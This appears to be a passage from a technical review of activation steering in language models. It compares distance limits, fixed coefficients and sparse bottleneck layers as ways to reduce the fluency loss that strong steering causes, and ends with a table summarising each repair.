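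The fixed coefficients provide a fairer comparison. Across six models and three open-ended tasks, a fixed coefficient and the distance limit had effects within 0.01 of each other in four cases, and the fixed coefficient gave lower perplexity in three. In many other cases the distance limit had a much larger effect, but stronger fixed coefficients might have matched it. Choosing the strength separately for each activation may still be useful, since one coefficient rarely suits every task.

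The limit doesn't guarantee that the activations are ordinary, either. The calculation ignores directions that hold 60% of the variance, and the reference group comes from the ends of prompts, while the method also steers generated tokens. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, loosening the limit slightly improved the steering effect. To test whether distance causes the breakdown, researchers would need to compare pushes that have the same effect but leave the activations at different distances.

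### Changing the network

Another approach is to train a network whose components filter out unusual activations. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse bottleneck before every MLP. The bottleneck replaces the MLP's input with a combination of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary, and scales the result to the input's original length. The MLP therefore receives only what the selected directions can represent.

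If steering adds unusual components that don't match any selected direction, the bottleneck should remove them before they reach the MLP. The dictionary's directions are also nearly perpendicular (the cosine between any two is at most about 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one), so a push along one direction adds little to the others.

Mack and colleagues steered the model at different strengths, following Luo and colleagues' protocol. The model's highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, though both scores are low on the protocol's scale of 0 to 2. Its fluency also fell more slowly than the transformer's as steering grew stronger, so the bottleneck reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

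The two kinds of model differ in more than the bottleneck. The researchers matched them on prediction loss to within about 1%, but the models with bottlenecks needed 20 billion training tokens to reach that loss, about 7 to 9 times as many as the ordinary models. The extra training could have made them more robust. The bottleneck also restores the length of its input, and its dictionary may supply better steering directions than a sparse autoencoder trained afterwards.

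Attention still receives the unfiltered stream, which may be why some damage remains. A closer test would train both models equally, steer them along the same directions, and measure how much of the steering vector each bottleneck removes. If, at the same concept score, fluency fell least where the bottleneck removed more of the unusual components, that would be good evidence that those components damage the MLP's output.

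### The repairs side by side

| Repair | Fault addressed | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original length | Activation too long | Little change, or worse at high doses, when tested without other safeguards | Excess length is not the main cause |
| Lengthening by 20% | Original length too short for a strong rotation | Perplexity 1.8 times lower at a cosine of 0.7, but still 84 times normal | Length affects the damage but doesn't explain the collapse |
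| Denoising with a diffusion model | Activation unlikely on ordinary text | Better fluency at equal effect, with breakdown at higher doses | Unusual activations probably contribute |
| Curveball steering | Straight path leaves a curved surface | Stronger effects on most choice questions, mixed results on open-ended text | Effect on breakdown unknown |
| In-Distribution Steering | Activation too far from a reference group | Avoids MERA's collapse, but usually no more fluent than a fixed coefficient at equal effect | Limiting the dose helps, but distance may not be the cause |
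| Sparse bottlenecks | MLPs receive unusual inputs | Peak concept score of 0.23 against 0.18, slower loss of fluency | Filtering may help, but training also differed |
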